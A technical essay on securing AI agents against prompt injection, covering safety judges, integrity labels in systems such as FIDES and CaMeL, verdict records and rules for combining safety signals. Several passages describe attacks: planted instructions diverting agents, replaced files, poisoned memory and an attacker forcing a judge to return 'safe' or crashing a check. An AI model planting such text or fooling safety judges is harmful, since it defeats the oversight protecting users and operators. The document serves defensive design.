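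The last row shows that the question put to the judge matters as much as the material it is given. The harmless sessions in this part of the test also contain planted instructions, but the agent ignores them. A judge that rates the whole conversation reacts to the instruction in both cases, and even at its best threshold it flagged 63% of the harmless sessions. Asking about the agent's action fixed most of this, but on most of the models tested, judges given that question still flagged 28% to 48% of sessions in which the agent immediately refused a harmful request.

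The planted instructions in this test were written to mislead the agent, not the judge, so the results don't show that a judge can safely read everything if it is asked the right question. Pramod and colleagues write that good performance on such a test is not evidence of robustness against a deliberate adversary. Their figures measure how much withholding text worsens the judge's performance, but not how much protection it gives.

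### Passing on only selected fields

A program can keep some of the evidence by extracting the fields the judge needs. For the bill, it could pass on the sender's address, the amount and the account number, after checking that each has the right format. The judge can then compare the account number with the payment without reading the rest of the email.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to protect an agent called Prudentia on imitations of Reddit and GitLab. A program hid everything users had written, such as posts, and left the sites' own buttons and text boxes visible. Planted instructions diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of runs, depending on the model and the site, and never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia also completed as many tasks as the ordinary agent or more, because the planted text no longer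 confused it. But the tasks were to upvote a post or comment on it, which the agent could do without reading it. Hiding posts would hinder an agent much more if its task were to answer a question in one.

Whoever designs the extraction also has to predict which fields will matter. A judge that gets only the amount and the account number will miss a statement in the email that the account details changed yesterday, which is a common sign of fraud. A field that accepts free text, such as a subject line, can still contain an instruction.

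A second model can summarize untrusted text for the judge and cover things that nobody anticipated, but its summary can also bias the judge. Pramod and colleagues tested this arrangement in a judge with two roles, one that reads and one that decides. On the split-up requests, about a quarter of the harmless sessions received the highest possible score, so no threshold could keep false alarms below 10%. A follow-up check attributed most of this to the reader's summary, which had made the deciding role more likely to judge sessions dangerous. A different pair of roles, in which one quotes passages and the other scores them, worked well, with a recall of 93.2% on split-up requests and 99.5% on planted instructions. However, quoting gives the attacker's exact words to the role that decides. Neither arrangement isolates the judge the way a checked number or date does.

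### Marking sources and limiting answers

Marking each passage with its source keeps all the evidence. For example, the prompt might state that the next paragraph comes from a web page and that the judge should not follow instructions in it. This takes almost no effort and probably helps. But the mark is only text, and a judge may disregard it, given the finding that writing style can outweigh speaker tags.

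Another option is to restrict the answers a model can give. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach when an agent needs a fact from an untrusted email, such as whether it asks for a meeting. A separate model reads the email and can answer only yes or no, so the sender can influence at most one bit of what the agent learns. With n possible answers, the limit is log₂ n bits, or 3 bits for eight answers. The agent loses any detail the allowed answers don't cover.

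Restricting a safety judge to "allow" or "block" prevents it from passing on planted text in its explanation, for example to the agent or a human reviewer. It does not protect the verdict, which is what the attacker wants to change. It also removes the judge's reasons, which might have helped a reviewer notice that something was wrong. The restriction is more useful for narrow factual questions whose answers do not settle the case by themselves.

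### How integrity labels work

A program can withhold untrusted text only if it knows which text is untrusted. Content provenance records who wrote each piece of text and whether that source is trusted, usually as an integrity label that the program stores alongside the data.

The simplest scheme has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). A program attaches them when data enters the system, and different parts of the same message can get different labels. For example, mail servers can often authenticate a sender's address, but they cannot verify that the body of the email is trustworthy.

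When a model or a program combines several inputs, the result is only as trusted as the least trusted of them. If z is made from x and y, its label is

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y), with T ⊔ U = U.

The symbol ⊔, called a join, here picks the less trusted of two labels. The rule is deliberately cautious. An answer gets the label U even if the model completely ignored the untrusted input, because it is hard to establish which parts of a prompt affected the answer. Costa and colleagues mention research that tries to identify the messages that affected the answer and generates it again from those alone, which can justify a more trusted label.

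A more detailed label lists everyone who could have written the data, and a join combines the lists. If Alice and Bob can edit one document and Bob and Carol can edit another, text made from both has Alice, Bob and Carol as possible authors.

Under this rule, labels can only get worse as an agent works, and the agent might soon be unable to do anything important. Systems therefore need endorsement, an explicit decision to relabel untrusted data as trusted. In Prudentia, the agent can ask the user to endorse a piece of data. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten tasks. If the user endorses the email, the agent can carry out all ten without asking the user to approve each one. But endorsement covers the whole email, so the agent could also carry out a task the user overlooked.

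A program can also endorse data automatically if all its possible values are harmless. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes an agent that sorts incoming email into a few fixed categories and uses the category as the subject of its reply. The sender of a misleading email can make the agent choose the wrong category, but cannot put their own words into the subject line.

### A summary made from a request and a web page

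Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the refund policy on a shop's web page and email the summary to a colleague, Dana. The page also has a section for customer comments.

| Item | Who could have influenced it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | the user | trusted |
| Dana's address, as given in the request | the user | trusted |
| The text of the page | the shop and its customers | untrusted |
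| The summary | the user, the shop and its customers | untrusted |

The summary is untrusted even though the agent wrote it at the user's request. Without a label, a judge that later reads the email would have no indication that a stranger's comment may have shaped it.

What the agent can do next depends on which model read the page. If the model that plans the agent's actions read it, everything that model proposes afterwards is untrusted, including its decision to send an email and its choice of recipient. A policy that requires a trusted decision would then block the email, even if the page was harmless. If a separate model without tools read the page and wrote the summary, and the planning model handled only a placeholder for it, the decision and the recipient would still be trusted. The policy could then allow the email, because only its body would be untrusted. Customers who comment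 on the page might distort the summary, but they could not change who receives it.

A safety judge that reviews the email can get the user's request, the name of the tool and Dana's address, with a note in place of the body. The judge can then decide whether the user wanted an email sent to Dana, but not whether the body contains a fraudulent link. To check the body, code can search it for links, or the user can read the summary and endorse it. The user's endorsement makes the summary trusted, so the program can pass it to the judge.

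### FIDES and CaMeL

Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans and calls tools but does not read untrusted text directly, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but cannot call tools. Two systems from 2025, FIDES and CaMeL, combine this pattern with labels.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, works as follows.

1. Each tool result arrives with labels on its fields.
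2. If a field is less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool unseen, or have the quarantined model answer a question about it.
4. The planning model can also open the variable, but everything it proposes afterwards then counts as untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, code compares the labels with a policy and blocks the call if they do not satisfy it.

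In CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call. According to Wang, Zou and colleagues, CaMeL's policy for email requires that the recipients come from the user and be allowed to read the email's contents. Unlike FIDES, CaMeL does not let the plan depend on what the tools return, so it is harder to divert but less flexible.

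Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Excluding cases that the benchmark misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES without its policy checks. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. The next table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
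| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks alone make the ordinary agent secure but often unable to complete its tasks. FIDES completes more tasks, but its 50% average is still below the unprotected agent's 84%. A stronger model narrows the gap, and with OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

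The perfect security score depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but an operator who labels real data can't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

Garby and colleagues independently tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two newer models. With policy checks, no attack succeeded in the runs that finished, but CaMeL completed only 37.5% of tasks when there was no attack. Without the checks, it completed 66.7% with one model and 70.8% with the other, and 5 of 622 attacks succeeded. CaMeL's separation between models therefore stopped nearly all the attacks, and the checks stopped the rest but cut completed tasks by almost half. These completion rates are imprecise because there were only 16 different tasks.

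Their own agent, Randori, always enforces its checks, but its planning model can endorse data when it writes the plan, before any outside text arrives. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the tasks. Across three models, it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. Part of its advantage may come from applying only some of CaMeL's policies, but endorsement clearly helped, since completion with one model fell from 75% to 62.5% without it. Endorsement also allowed the two successful attacks. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. No label can distinguish the replaced file from a genuine bill, because the user did ask the agent to follow the file.

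Labels also don't help when an attack leaves the flow of data unchanged. Wang, Zou and colleagues give the example of an email that goes to the right recipient but contains a phishing advertisement.

### What later tests add

Comparing protected agents with unprotected ones may be unfair, because an unprotected agent needs a human to approve its important actions. Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also built FIDES, therefore counted the approvals each agent needed on the AgentDojo tasks it completed. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed 48.2 approvals on average, the same agent with label checks needed 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8. People approve almost everything when they see too many prompts, so reducing the number of requests may itself improve safety.

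Prudentia builds on FIDES and also gives the planning model information about the labels and policies, so the model can avoid plans the checks would block. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

CaMeL's planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it, so it needs to know the output's format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that the tool descriptions in two benchmarks did not specify the format, and that the researchers had to add it to get reasonable results. They consider this a modest, one-time job. It may be harder for tools from unknown developers, many of whom do not even fill in MCP's four annotation fields.

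*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent used. The FIDES version added 29.6 times as many, because it called the planning model again at every step with the full history.

Wang, Li and colleagues argue that most benchmarks favour defences that ignore outside text, because the user's request already contains everything the agent needs to plan. They built a test in which the agent has to act on what it finds, for example by following a configuration file. None of the eight defences they tried combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low delay.

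### Labels that code enforces and labels that a judge reads

A label of where text came from can be used as a safeguard in two ways. Code can enforce the label by storing it outside the text and comparing it with a policy before the call runs, so nothing written in a web page can change the result. Alternatively, a language model judge can read the label as one more piece of evidence in its prompt, but the judge may give it too little weight.

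In Prudentia, the planning model reads the labels and code enforces them. Reading the labels helps the model choose a plan that the code will allow. If the model misunderstands or ignores them, the agent may waste time or ask for unnecessary approvals, but the code still blocks the disallowed call. A system that only told a judge which passages were untrusted would have no code to block the call if the judge made the same mistake.

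Reliable enforcement depends on code that tracks the labels correctly. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted after a program inserted it into a longer piece of text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that several Python features make it hard to prove where information can flow. Garby and colleagues wrote their own system in a language that allows a computer to check such proofs. Its guarantee still assumes that somebody labelled the sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool.

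### The label on a verdict

The rule for combining labels also applies to judges, so a judge that reads untrusted text gives an untrusted verdict. A program that lets such a verdict approve a dangerous call endorses the verdict, even if the designer didn't think of it that way. Costa and colleagues argue that a policy may accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text, because such a small answer is unlikely to carry an attack. That is reasonable when the question is whether an email mentions a meeting, but much less so when it is whether a call is safe.

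Judging tools is harder than judging actions in this respect. FIDES, CaMeL and Prudentia assume that tools and their descriptions are trustworthy and only the data the tools fetch may be hostile. In agent safety classification, the tool's supplier may be the party being judged. In case A, the judge has only the description of sync_view to go on. If the program withholds that description because the supplier is untrusted, the judge has almost nothing to read. If the program passes it on, a "read-only" verdict depends on the supplier's word and deserves little more trust than the supplier's own read-only annotation. A judge that could read the tool's source code would have better evidence, since code that deletes files does so regardless of the tool's description, although the supplier also writes the comments in that code.

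## Recording the source of each verdict

Verdict provenance is a record of whether a risk class came from the supplier's declaration, a fixed rule or a language model judge, along with the inputs used and the time. Without this record, a reader can't tell which of the three produced a stored verdict of "read-only". Verdict provenance is distinct from content provenance, which concerns who wrote a piece of text.

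### A sample record

Suppose the judge in case A classified sync_view as read-only from its description. The supplier later published the source code, and the judge read it and found that the tool overwrites files. The record might then look like this (all values are invented):

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Tool | sync_view 1.4.2, with a fingerprint of its definition and code |
| Risk class | destructive |
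| Signal that set it | judge |
| Other signals | no declaration, no matching rule |
| Inputs read | name, description and source code, all from the supplier |
| Model | exact version and settings |
| Policy | version 7 |
| Date | 12 November 2026 |
| Displaced verdict | read-only, from the judge on 3 August 2026, based on name and description |

The fingerprint is a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes whenever the file changes. The model field needs more than a product name, because a supplier may update a model without renaming it. Shi and colleagues, for example, give the dated version and temperature setting of the model used in DCIChecker.

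Records of single actions need similar fields. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, studied a program that approves or denies agents' calls and stores each call's input, the policy version and the result of every rule. If the data a rule needs is unavailable and the program decides without it, the record marks the rule as "not evaluated" so that readers don't mistake the missing check for a pass.

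Most logs contain much less. *Brain API* (2026) lists six questions an auditor might ask about a decision, such as whether anyone can reproduce it. An auditor could answer all six from the paper's full record, but only two from an ordinary log with one proposal and one verdict. The perfect score means little because the questions and the record come from the same paper, but the log's low score shows what a bare verdict leaves out. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives audits a third possible outcome, for cases where a missing field makes it impossible to decide whether the agent complied.

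### Failures that a record prevents

A host might save the judge's "read-only" verdict on sync_view in the same yes-or-no field that holds suppliers' declarations. A policy engine that later reads this field would mistake the judge's guess for the supplier's declaration. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) describes the same failure in agents with long-term memory. A planted document claims that the user prefers public disclosure, and a model summarises the claim into the user's profile. In a later session, the agent tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly."

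He and Yu address this by giving every stored entry a type and restricting how types can change. A model's guess may become a hypothesis, but nothing derived from a guess may become an observation or a report from a named source. In 24 hand-written test cases, their program stopped all 19 unsafe statements and let through all 5 supported ones. A simpler rule that relied on source tags let through 18 of the 19 unsafe statements. He and Yu wrote both the rules and the cases, and the test used no language model, so it shows only that the program follows its rules. It does illustrate that a source tag gives little protection unless code restricts what can be done with the entry.

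**A stored verdict can become outdated when the tool changes.** According to Shi and colleagues, descriptions can stop matching code without any attack, because developers change the code and forget to update the description. Likewise, if a weather tool starts saving each user's queries, an earlier "read-only" verdict becomes false. A host that compares fingerprints before reusing a verdict will detect the new code, but for tools that run on suppliers' own machines, it can fingerprint only the definition.

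In case C, the supplier declares archive_records destructive and the judge classifies it as harmless. If the system stores only the winning answer, nobody can later find out that the two disagreed, and the team can't measure how often the judge is right in such conflicts. Shaw's program avoids this for roles that it only observes. When the policy would deny a call but the call runs anyway, the program records both the denial and the decision that took effect. *Eywa* (2026), a memory system for agents, never rewrites raw evidence and marks the conclusions drawn from it as accepted, repaired, superseded or rejected.

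Records must survive to prevent these failures. Many systems link their records in a hash chain, in which each record includes a hash of the one before it, so that any change to an old record is detectable. But a chain that has lost its newest records still looks intact. Shaw's program therefore saves each decision to disk before it answers the agent. In 70 runs with crashes, full disks and other faults, covering about 156,000 requests, the chain contained every decision the program returned. When Shaw let the database confirm records before they reached the disk, crashes destroyed 7 decisions that agents had already received, yet every chain still passed its check. The records don't show whether an agent acted on a decision, and 4,548 decisions reached the agent's software after it had stopped waiting.

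### When two signals count as one

A second signal that agrees with the first may repeat it without confirming it. In the invented example of 1,000 tools, suppliers declare 60% of the 800 harmless tools safe, along with 10% of the 200 destructive ones. A declaration of safety therefore multiplies the odds that a tool is harmless by 6, from 4:1 to 24:1.

Suppose a judge calls 90% of harmless tools and 15% of destructive tools harmless, which is also a factor of 6. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the supplier's, the two signals together multiply the odds by 36, to 144 to 1. If the judge simply copies the declaration, its agreement adds nothing and the factor remains 6. In general, for signals s₁ and s₂,

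combined factor = P(s₁ | harmless) / P(s₁ | destructive) × P(s₂ | harmless, s₁) / P(s₂ | destructive, s₁).

When s₂ copies s₁, the second fraction equals 1.

Most real cases lie in between. A supplier who falsely declares a tool safe has probably also written a reassuring description, so a judge that reads the description will do worse on such tools. The middle row assumes that the judge clears 60% of these tools instead of 15%.

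| Judge's relation to the declaration | Harmless tools both clear | Destructive tools both clear | Share destructive | Combined factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent | 432 | 3 | 0.7% | 36 |
| misled by the same supplier | 432 | 12 | 2.7% | 9 |
| copies it | 480 | 20 | 4.0% | 6 |

A designer who assumes independence when the judge is only copying would underestimate the risk almost sixfold. The designer would conclude from the earlier comparison of losses and prompts that skipping the prompt is worthwhile for losses up to 145 times as bad as a prompt, when the true limit is 25.

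The sources can depend on one another in several ways. If a coding model wrote the annotation, a judge built on a similar model may repeat its mistake. Rules can also depend on declarations. Yao and colleagues flagged destructive tools with a program that looks at annotations and descriptions as well as names. In Liu and colleagues' shell-command system, the judge receives the evidence that the rules have gathered. This probably improves its verdicts, but it also means that the judge's agreement with the rules is weak confirmation.

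He and Yu call this problem "false corroboration" and propose a test for it. They trace each of two entries back to its original sources, R₁ and R₂, and count the entries as independent only if both sets are non-empty and R₁ ∩ R₂ = ∅. A declaration and a judge that reads the description fail the test because both trace back to the supplier. The "inputs read" field in the record makes this check possible. The test is strict enough to also reject a judge that read the supplier's source code, although code is much better evidence than a description.

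The test can also be too lenient, because judges that read different texts may still share mistakes from their training. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a group of n is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were individually right in 91% to 93% of cases, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. Choosing judges from different companies therefore does not make them independent. Mixing frontier models with small open ones gave more independent evidence, though on one of two datasets the three frontier models alone had a more accurate majority vote.

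Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. The tasks in both studies were comparisons of chatbot answers and questions about whether one sentence follows from another, so the exact figures may not carry over to agent safety.

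### Weak supervision

To allow for dependence, a designer has to know how accurate each signal is and which signals share errors. Weak supervision methods estimate both without correct labels for every case. The best-known weak supervision system is *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), which produces training data for other models. Users write small programs that each label a case or abstain. Snorkel runs these programs on a large unlabelled collection, estimates each program's accuracy from how often the programs agree, and combines their votes into a probability for each case. Models trained on these labels performed, on average, within 3.6% of models trained on large hand-labelled sets.

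A later method by Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Let each signal vote +1 for harmless or −1 for dangerous, and let a be twice its accuracy minus 1. If the errors of signals 1 and 2 are independent, the average product of their votes, E₁₂, equals a₁a₂. A third independent signal provides two more equations, and together they give

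a₁ = √(E₁₂ · E₁₃ / E₂₃).

For example, suppose a rule and a declaration agree on 74% of cases, the rule and a judge on 70%, and the declaration and the judge on 65%. The average products are then 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, so we can estimate without any labeled cases that a₁ for the rule is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%.

But if the judge copies a declaration that is right 80% of the time, the two always agree, so the same formula counts the copying as evidence of reliability and rates both as 100% accurate. It now rates the rule, which is actually 90% accurate, at 74%. The Snorkel paper gives a more extreme example, in which five identical sources that are right half the time are rated at 100%, and five independent sources that are right 99% of the time are rated at 50%.

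Users can prevent this by specifying which signals depend on each other. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) describes a way to find such links from the votes alone, and verdict records would reveal many of them directly. But if a safety pipeline has only three signals, linking the judge to the declaration leaves fewer than three independent ones, and the equations above have no unique solution. Ratner, Hancock and colleagues (2018), in *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision*, found that many patterns of dependence cause this problem, and their system warns users when it occurs.

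Agent safety also lacks other things these methods need:

- **Overlapping votes.** Many MCP tools declare nothing and match no rule. According to Ratner, Bach and colleagues, when few cases get more than one vote, even ideal weights rarely change the result of a simple majority.
- **Signals that work on both classes.** *Learning Hyper Label Model for Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022) assumes that for each class, most sources do better than chance. A rule that catches few destructive tools violates this if the system counts its silence as a vote for "harmless".
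- **Honest sources.** A hostile supplier can declare a thousand harmless tools correctly and lie about one. Its estimated accuracy would be excellent.

Individual errors also matter less in Snorkel, where a few wrong labels among thousands do little harm to the trained model. In safety classification, one wrong "harmless" verdict can lead to the loss of a database. Weak supervision is therefore more useful for finding weak or redundant signals than for approving individual calls. Even to find those signals, the team needs some cases with known answers. Snorkel's users work with a small labelled set during development, and Hossain and colleagues recommend one for measuring errors that judges share. The most informative cases to label are those where the signals disagree, and a team can find them only if it has kept the overruled verdicts.

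### When a stored verdict should expire

A judge's verdict depends on the tool's definition and code, the policy, and the judge model, so it should lapse when any of these changes. The record has a field for each, so code can check them. Even a cosmetic edit to the policy should count as a change.

For tools whose code the host cannot see, only a time limit on each verdict helps. If a share h of these tools changes in a way that matters each month, and the system reviews each verdict every T months, on average about hT/2 of the stored verdicts are out of date. With h = 1%, a review every six months leaves about 3% out of date, and a monthly review leaves about 0.5%. Nobody has published a good estimate of h, so a team would have to start with a guess and adjust it as reviews turn up changed tools.

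Some systems measure expiry in uses instead of months. In an experiment on agent memory in *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026), notes that a model writes after reading an outside document expire after 20 sessions. A note that merges several others takes their lowest trust level, their earliest expiry date and all their sources. The same merging rule would suit a server-wide risk class that summarises the verdicts on the server's tools.

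When a verdict expires, the tool is unclassified again, and the host returns to the cautious default. Expiry therefore adds some prompts for tools judged "harmless" but doesn't leave tools judged "destructive" unguarded. A proper review needs new evidence, such as the source code, a test run or a person's opinion, not just another run of the same judge. Teams with little time should first review "harmless" verdicts on tools that agents use often and that could do serious damage.

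### Storage and privacy

Detailed records of tools need little storage. At an assumed 2 kilobytes per record, one record for each of the 98,291 tools in the largest census would take about 200 megabytes. Recording actions is a greater burden, mainly because the agent has to wait for each record to be written. In Shaw's tests on a laptop, writing the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision, and one customer's agents could get about 58 decisions a second before delays became long. That rate, about five million calls a day, is enough for most companies, but a large operator would need to write records in batches or divide them among several chains.

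Privacy is a more serious objection. The inputs to a verdict can include passwords, private emails and customer data, and a log that collects them is an attractive target. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lets a policy redact fields that must not be stored in plain text. However, an auditor who cannot see an account number cannot check whether the agent paid the right account. A system can instead store a hash of the input, which lets somebody who still has the original confirm that the judge read it. For short inputs such as account numbers, the hash should include a secret key, or an attacker could find the number by trying every possibility.

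A sensible compromise is to delete the full inputs after a few weeks, once the team has investigated any incidents, and keep the rest of the record for as long as the verdict is in use. Most of the fields that prevent the failures above, such as the signal, the versions, the date and the displaced verdict, contain no personal data. But the judge's written reasons may quote the inputs, so the team should delete the reasons on the same schedule.

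## Rules for settling conflicts between signals

The system needs a precedence rule to settle conflicts between signals before a call runs. Each signal returns "safe", "dangerous" or no answer, and the rule turns these into a single result. If that result is also "no answer", the host uses its default.

Software that controls access to files and accounts has long had the same problem, because several policies can apply to one request and conflict. Most of the candidate rules for resolving such conflicts therefore already have standard definitions.

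### Definitions from access control

XACML, a standard for access policies from the industry body OASIS, gives each policy four possible results: "permit", "deny", "not applicable" and "indeterminate", which means an error prevented a proper result. The draft of version 4.0 keeps the same four. In agent safety classification, "permit" corresponds to "safe", "deny" to "dangerous" and "not applicable" to no answer.

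| Precedence rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed ranking by source | The answer of the highest-ranked source that gives one, for example fixed rules, then declarations, then the judge |
| First match wins | The first answer found by going down a written list of checks |
| Deny-overrides | "Dangerous" if any signal answers "dangerous"; otherwise "safe" if any answers "safe"; otherwise no answer |
| Permit-overrides | "Safe" if any signal answers "safe"; otherwise "dangerous" if any answers "dangerous"; otherwise no answer |
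| One-way override | The class set by trusted signals, which the other signals may raise but not lower |
| Weighing | A probability of danger calculated from all the answers, which the system compares with a threshold |

Under "first match wins", the result depends on the order of the rules. If an administrator puts a broad permission above a narrow prohibition, the prohibition never takes effect. Claude Code avoids this by checking all deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. A matching deny rule therefore always wins, as under deny-overrides. In the policy language Cedar, the order of policies doesn't matter. According to *Cedar* (2024), a policy that forbids a request always overrides one that permits it, and Cedar denies any request that no policy permits.

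XACML's "deny-unless-permit" rule is less strict than its name suggests, because a single permission overrides any number of denials. It differs from permit-overrides only in denying requests that no policy permits, so the result is always either permit or deny. Combining a judge with fixed rules this way would let the judge approve anything the fixed rules had blocked.

A check that fails with an error needs its own treatment. Suppose that the program that scans queries in case B crashes. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores a policy that produces an error, so the failed prohibition has no effect and the call runs if another policy permits it. This stops one faulty policy from blocking everyone's work, but an attacker might be able to crash a check on purpose with a malformed query. Under XACML's deny-overrides, the result is "indeterminate" if a rule that could have denied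 the request fails, even when another rule permits it. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a guard for agents' tool calls, is stricter still:

allow ⇔ (some permission applies) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no error occurs).

Many systems also have a class between "safe" and "dangerous" that sends the call to a person. AgentBound, the system described in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026), can permit an action, send it for review or deny it. It takes verdicts from the agent's access rights, the agent owner's written rules and a description of the action from the site where the action will run, then applies the most restrictive one. The site's description, which resembles a tool's declared metadata, can make the result stricter but cannot cancel a denial or a required review.

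### Weighing the answers

Of the rules above, only weighing takes into account how often each signal is right. *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Chair and Varshney, 1986) derives a rule that does this for surveillance with several sensors, each of which reports only whether it has detected something.

The derivation starts from Bayes' theorem. Let π be the share of calls that are dangerous, and let signal i have recall rᵢ and false positive rate fᵢ. If the signals err independently, both on dangerous calls and on harmless ones, the odds of danger are

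odds = π/(1 − π) × (one factor for each signal).

A signal that flags the call contributes the factor rᵢ/fᵢ, which says how much more often it flags dangerous calls than harmless ones. A signal that does not flag the call contributes (1 − rᵢ)/(1 − fᵢ). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the system stops the call if

log(π/(1 − π)) + Σ log(rᵢ/fᵢ) + Σ log((1 − rᵢ)/(1 − fᵢ)) > log λ,

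where the first sum covers the signals that flag the call and the second covers the rest. Reliable signals get large weights and unreliable ones small weights. *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016) used the same weights to combine detectors of blood infection in newborn babies.

The threshold λ comes from the earlier condition for skipping a prompt, p · L < c, where p is the probability of danger, L is the loss and c is the cost of a prompt. Rewriting this condition in terms of the odds of danger, p/(1 − p), gives λ = c/(L − c).

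Suppose a fixed rule has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.3%, a judge has a recall of 67% and a false positive rate of 11%, and 1% of calls are dangerous. Among 100,000 calls, the two signals combine as follows.

| Fixed rule | Judge | Dangerous calls | Harmless calls | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches | dangerous | 402 | 33 | 92% |
| matches | safe | 198 | 264 | 43% |
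| no match | dangerous | 268 | 10,857 | 2.4% |
| no match | safe | 132 | 87,846 | 0.15% |

In the second row, the rule flags a call that the judge labels "safe". The prior odds of danger are 1 to 99. The rule's match multiplies them by 0.60/0.003 = 200, and the judge's verdict multiplies them by 0.33/0.89 = 0.37, which gives odds of 0.75, or a probability of 43%. This is lower than the 67% from the rule's match alone, but few people would accept that risk for a call that could delete customer data. For a "safe" verdict to bring the probability below 10%, the judge would have to catch at least 95% of the dangerous calls that the rule flags.

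In the third row, the judge alone raises the alarm, and it is wrong about 40 times for every time it is right. Stopping the call may still be sensible if the possible loss is large. With these numbers, the best policy changes with the loss from a dangerous call, measured in prompts:

| Loss from a dangerous call | When to prompt |
|---|---|
| 1.1 to 2.3 prompts | only if both signals flag the call |
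| 2.3 to 42 prompts | whenever the fixed rule matches |
| 42 to 670 prompts | if either signal flags the call |
| more than 670 prompts | always |

When there are two signals and each either flags a call or doesn't, weighing them is therefore equivalent to one of the simpler rules. It still helps identify which simple rule best fits the consequences of errors. Weighing can do more when there are many signals or when the judge returns a usable confidence score.

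According to *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), weighing signals requires each sensor's error rates, the prior probabilities and the costs. Few teams have these figures. A team that does not know how common dangerous cases are can instead use the Neyman-Pearson rule, which sets a limit on false alarms and catches as many dangerous cases as that limit allows. This rule still requires the error rates, which the abstract of *Adaptive decision fusion for unequiprobable sources* says "are not readily available in practice". The system in that paper estimates them by treating the combined result as correct, so the estimates will be misleading if the signals share mistakes. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends the formula to dependent signals, but the team then has to know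 the correlations too.

### What an attacker does to the weights

*Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026) calls the rule optimal for decisions that are fixed, independent given the true state, and made with known probabilities. An attacker who can insert text into the judge's input changes those probabilities.

Suppose the attacker can make the judge return "safe" at will. If the judge returns "safe" for every call, its verdict carries no information, and the probability that a call matching the rule is dangerous stays at 67%. If the attacker manipulates only the dangerous calls, the probability is 69%, because the judge still flags some harmless calls but no dangerous ones. A system with the old weights would calculate 43% in both cases.

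In this example the error matters only when the loss is between about 1.5 and 2.3 times as bad as a prompt, because the judge is weak and its "safe" has little weight. A judge that was more accurate on honest material would do more harm under attack, unless it was also harder to manipulate. If its recall were 99% and its false positive rate 1%, the system would calculate a 2% risk after a forced "safe", when the true risk was still at least 67%, and would skip the prompt for losses up to 50 times as bad as a prompt.

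Several weak signals can add up in the same way. In the invented example of 1,000 tools, a supplier's declaration of safety divides the odds that a tool is dangerous by 6. A hostile supplier who makes that declaration and also misleads the weaker judge can lower the calculated risk from 67% to 11%.

### Cases A, B and C under each rule

The next table applies each rule to the three invented cases. For fixed ranking, the order is fixed rules, declarations, then the judge. For first match, the declaration comes first, because a host receives it before any call. For one-way override, the supplier and the judge may only raise a class. The last row uses the invented declaration rates for the 1,000 tools, the judge from the worked example and, in case B, that example's fixed rule. It ignores the absence of a fixed-rule match in cases A and C.

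| Precedence rule | A: sync_view | B: run_report | C: archive_records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking | safe | dangerous | dangerous |
| First match wins | safe | safe | dangerous |
| Deny-overrides | safe | dangerous | dangerous |
| Permit-overrides | safe | safe | safe |
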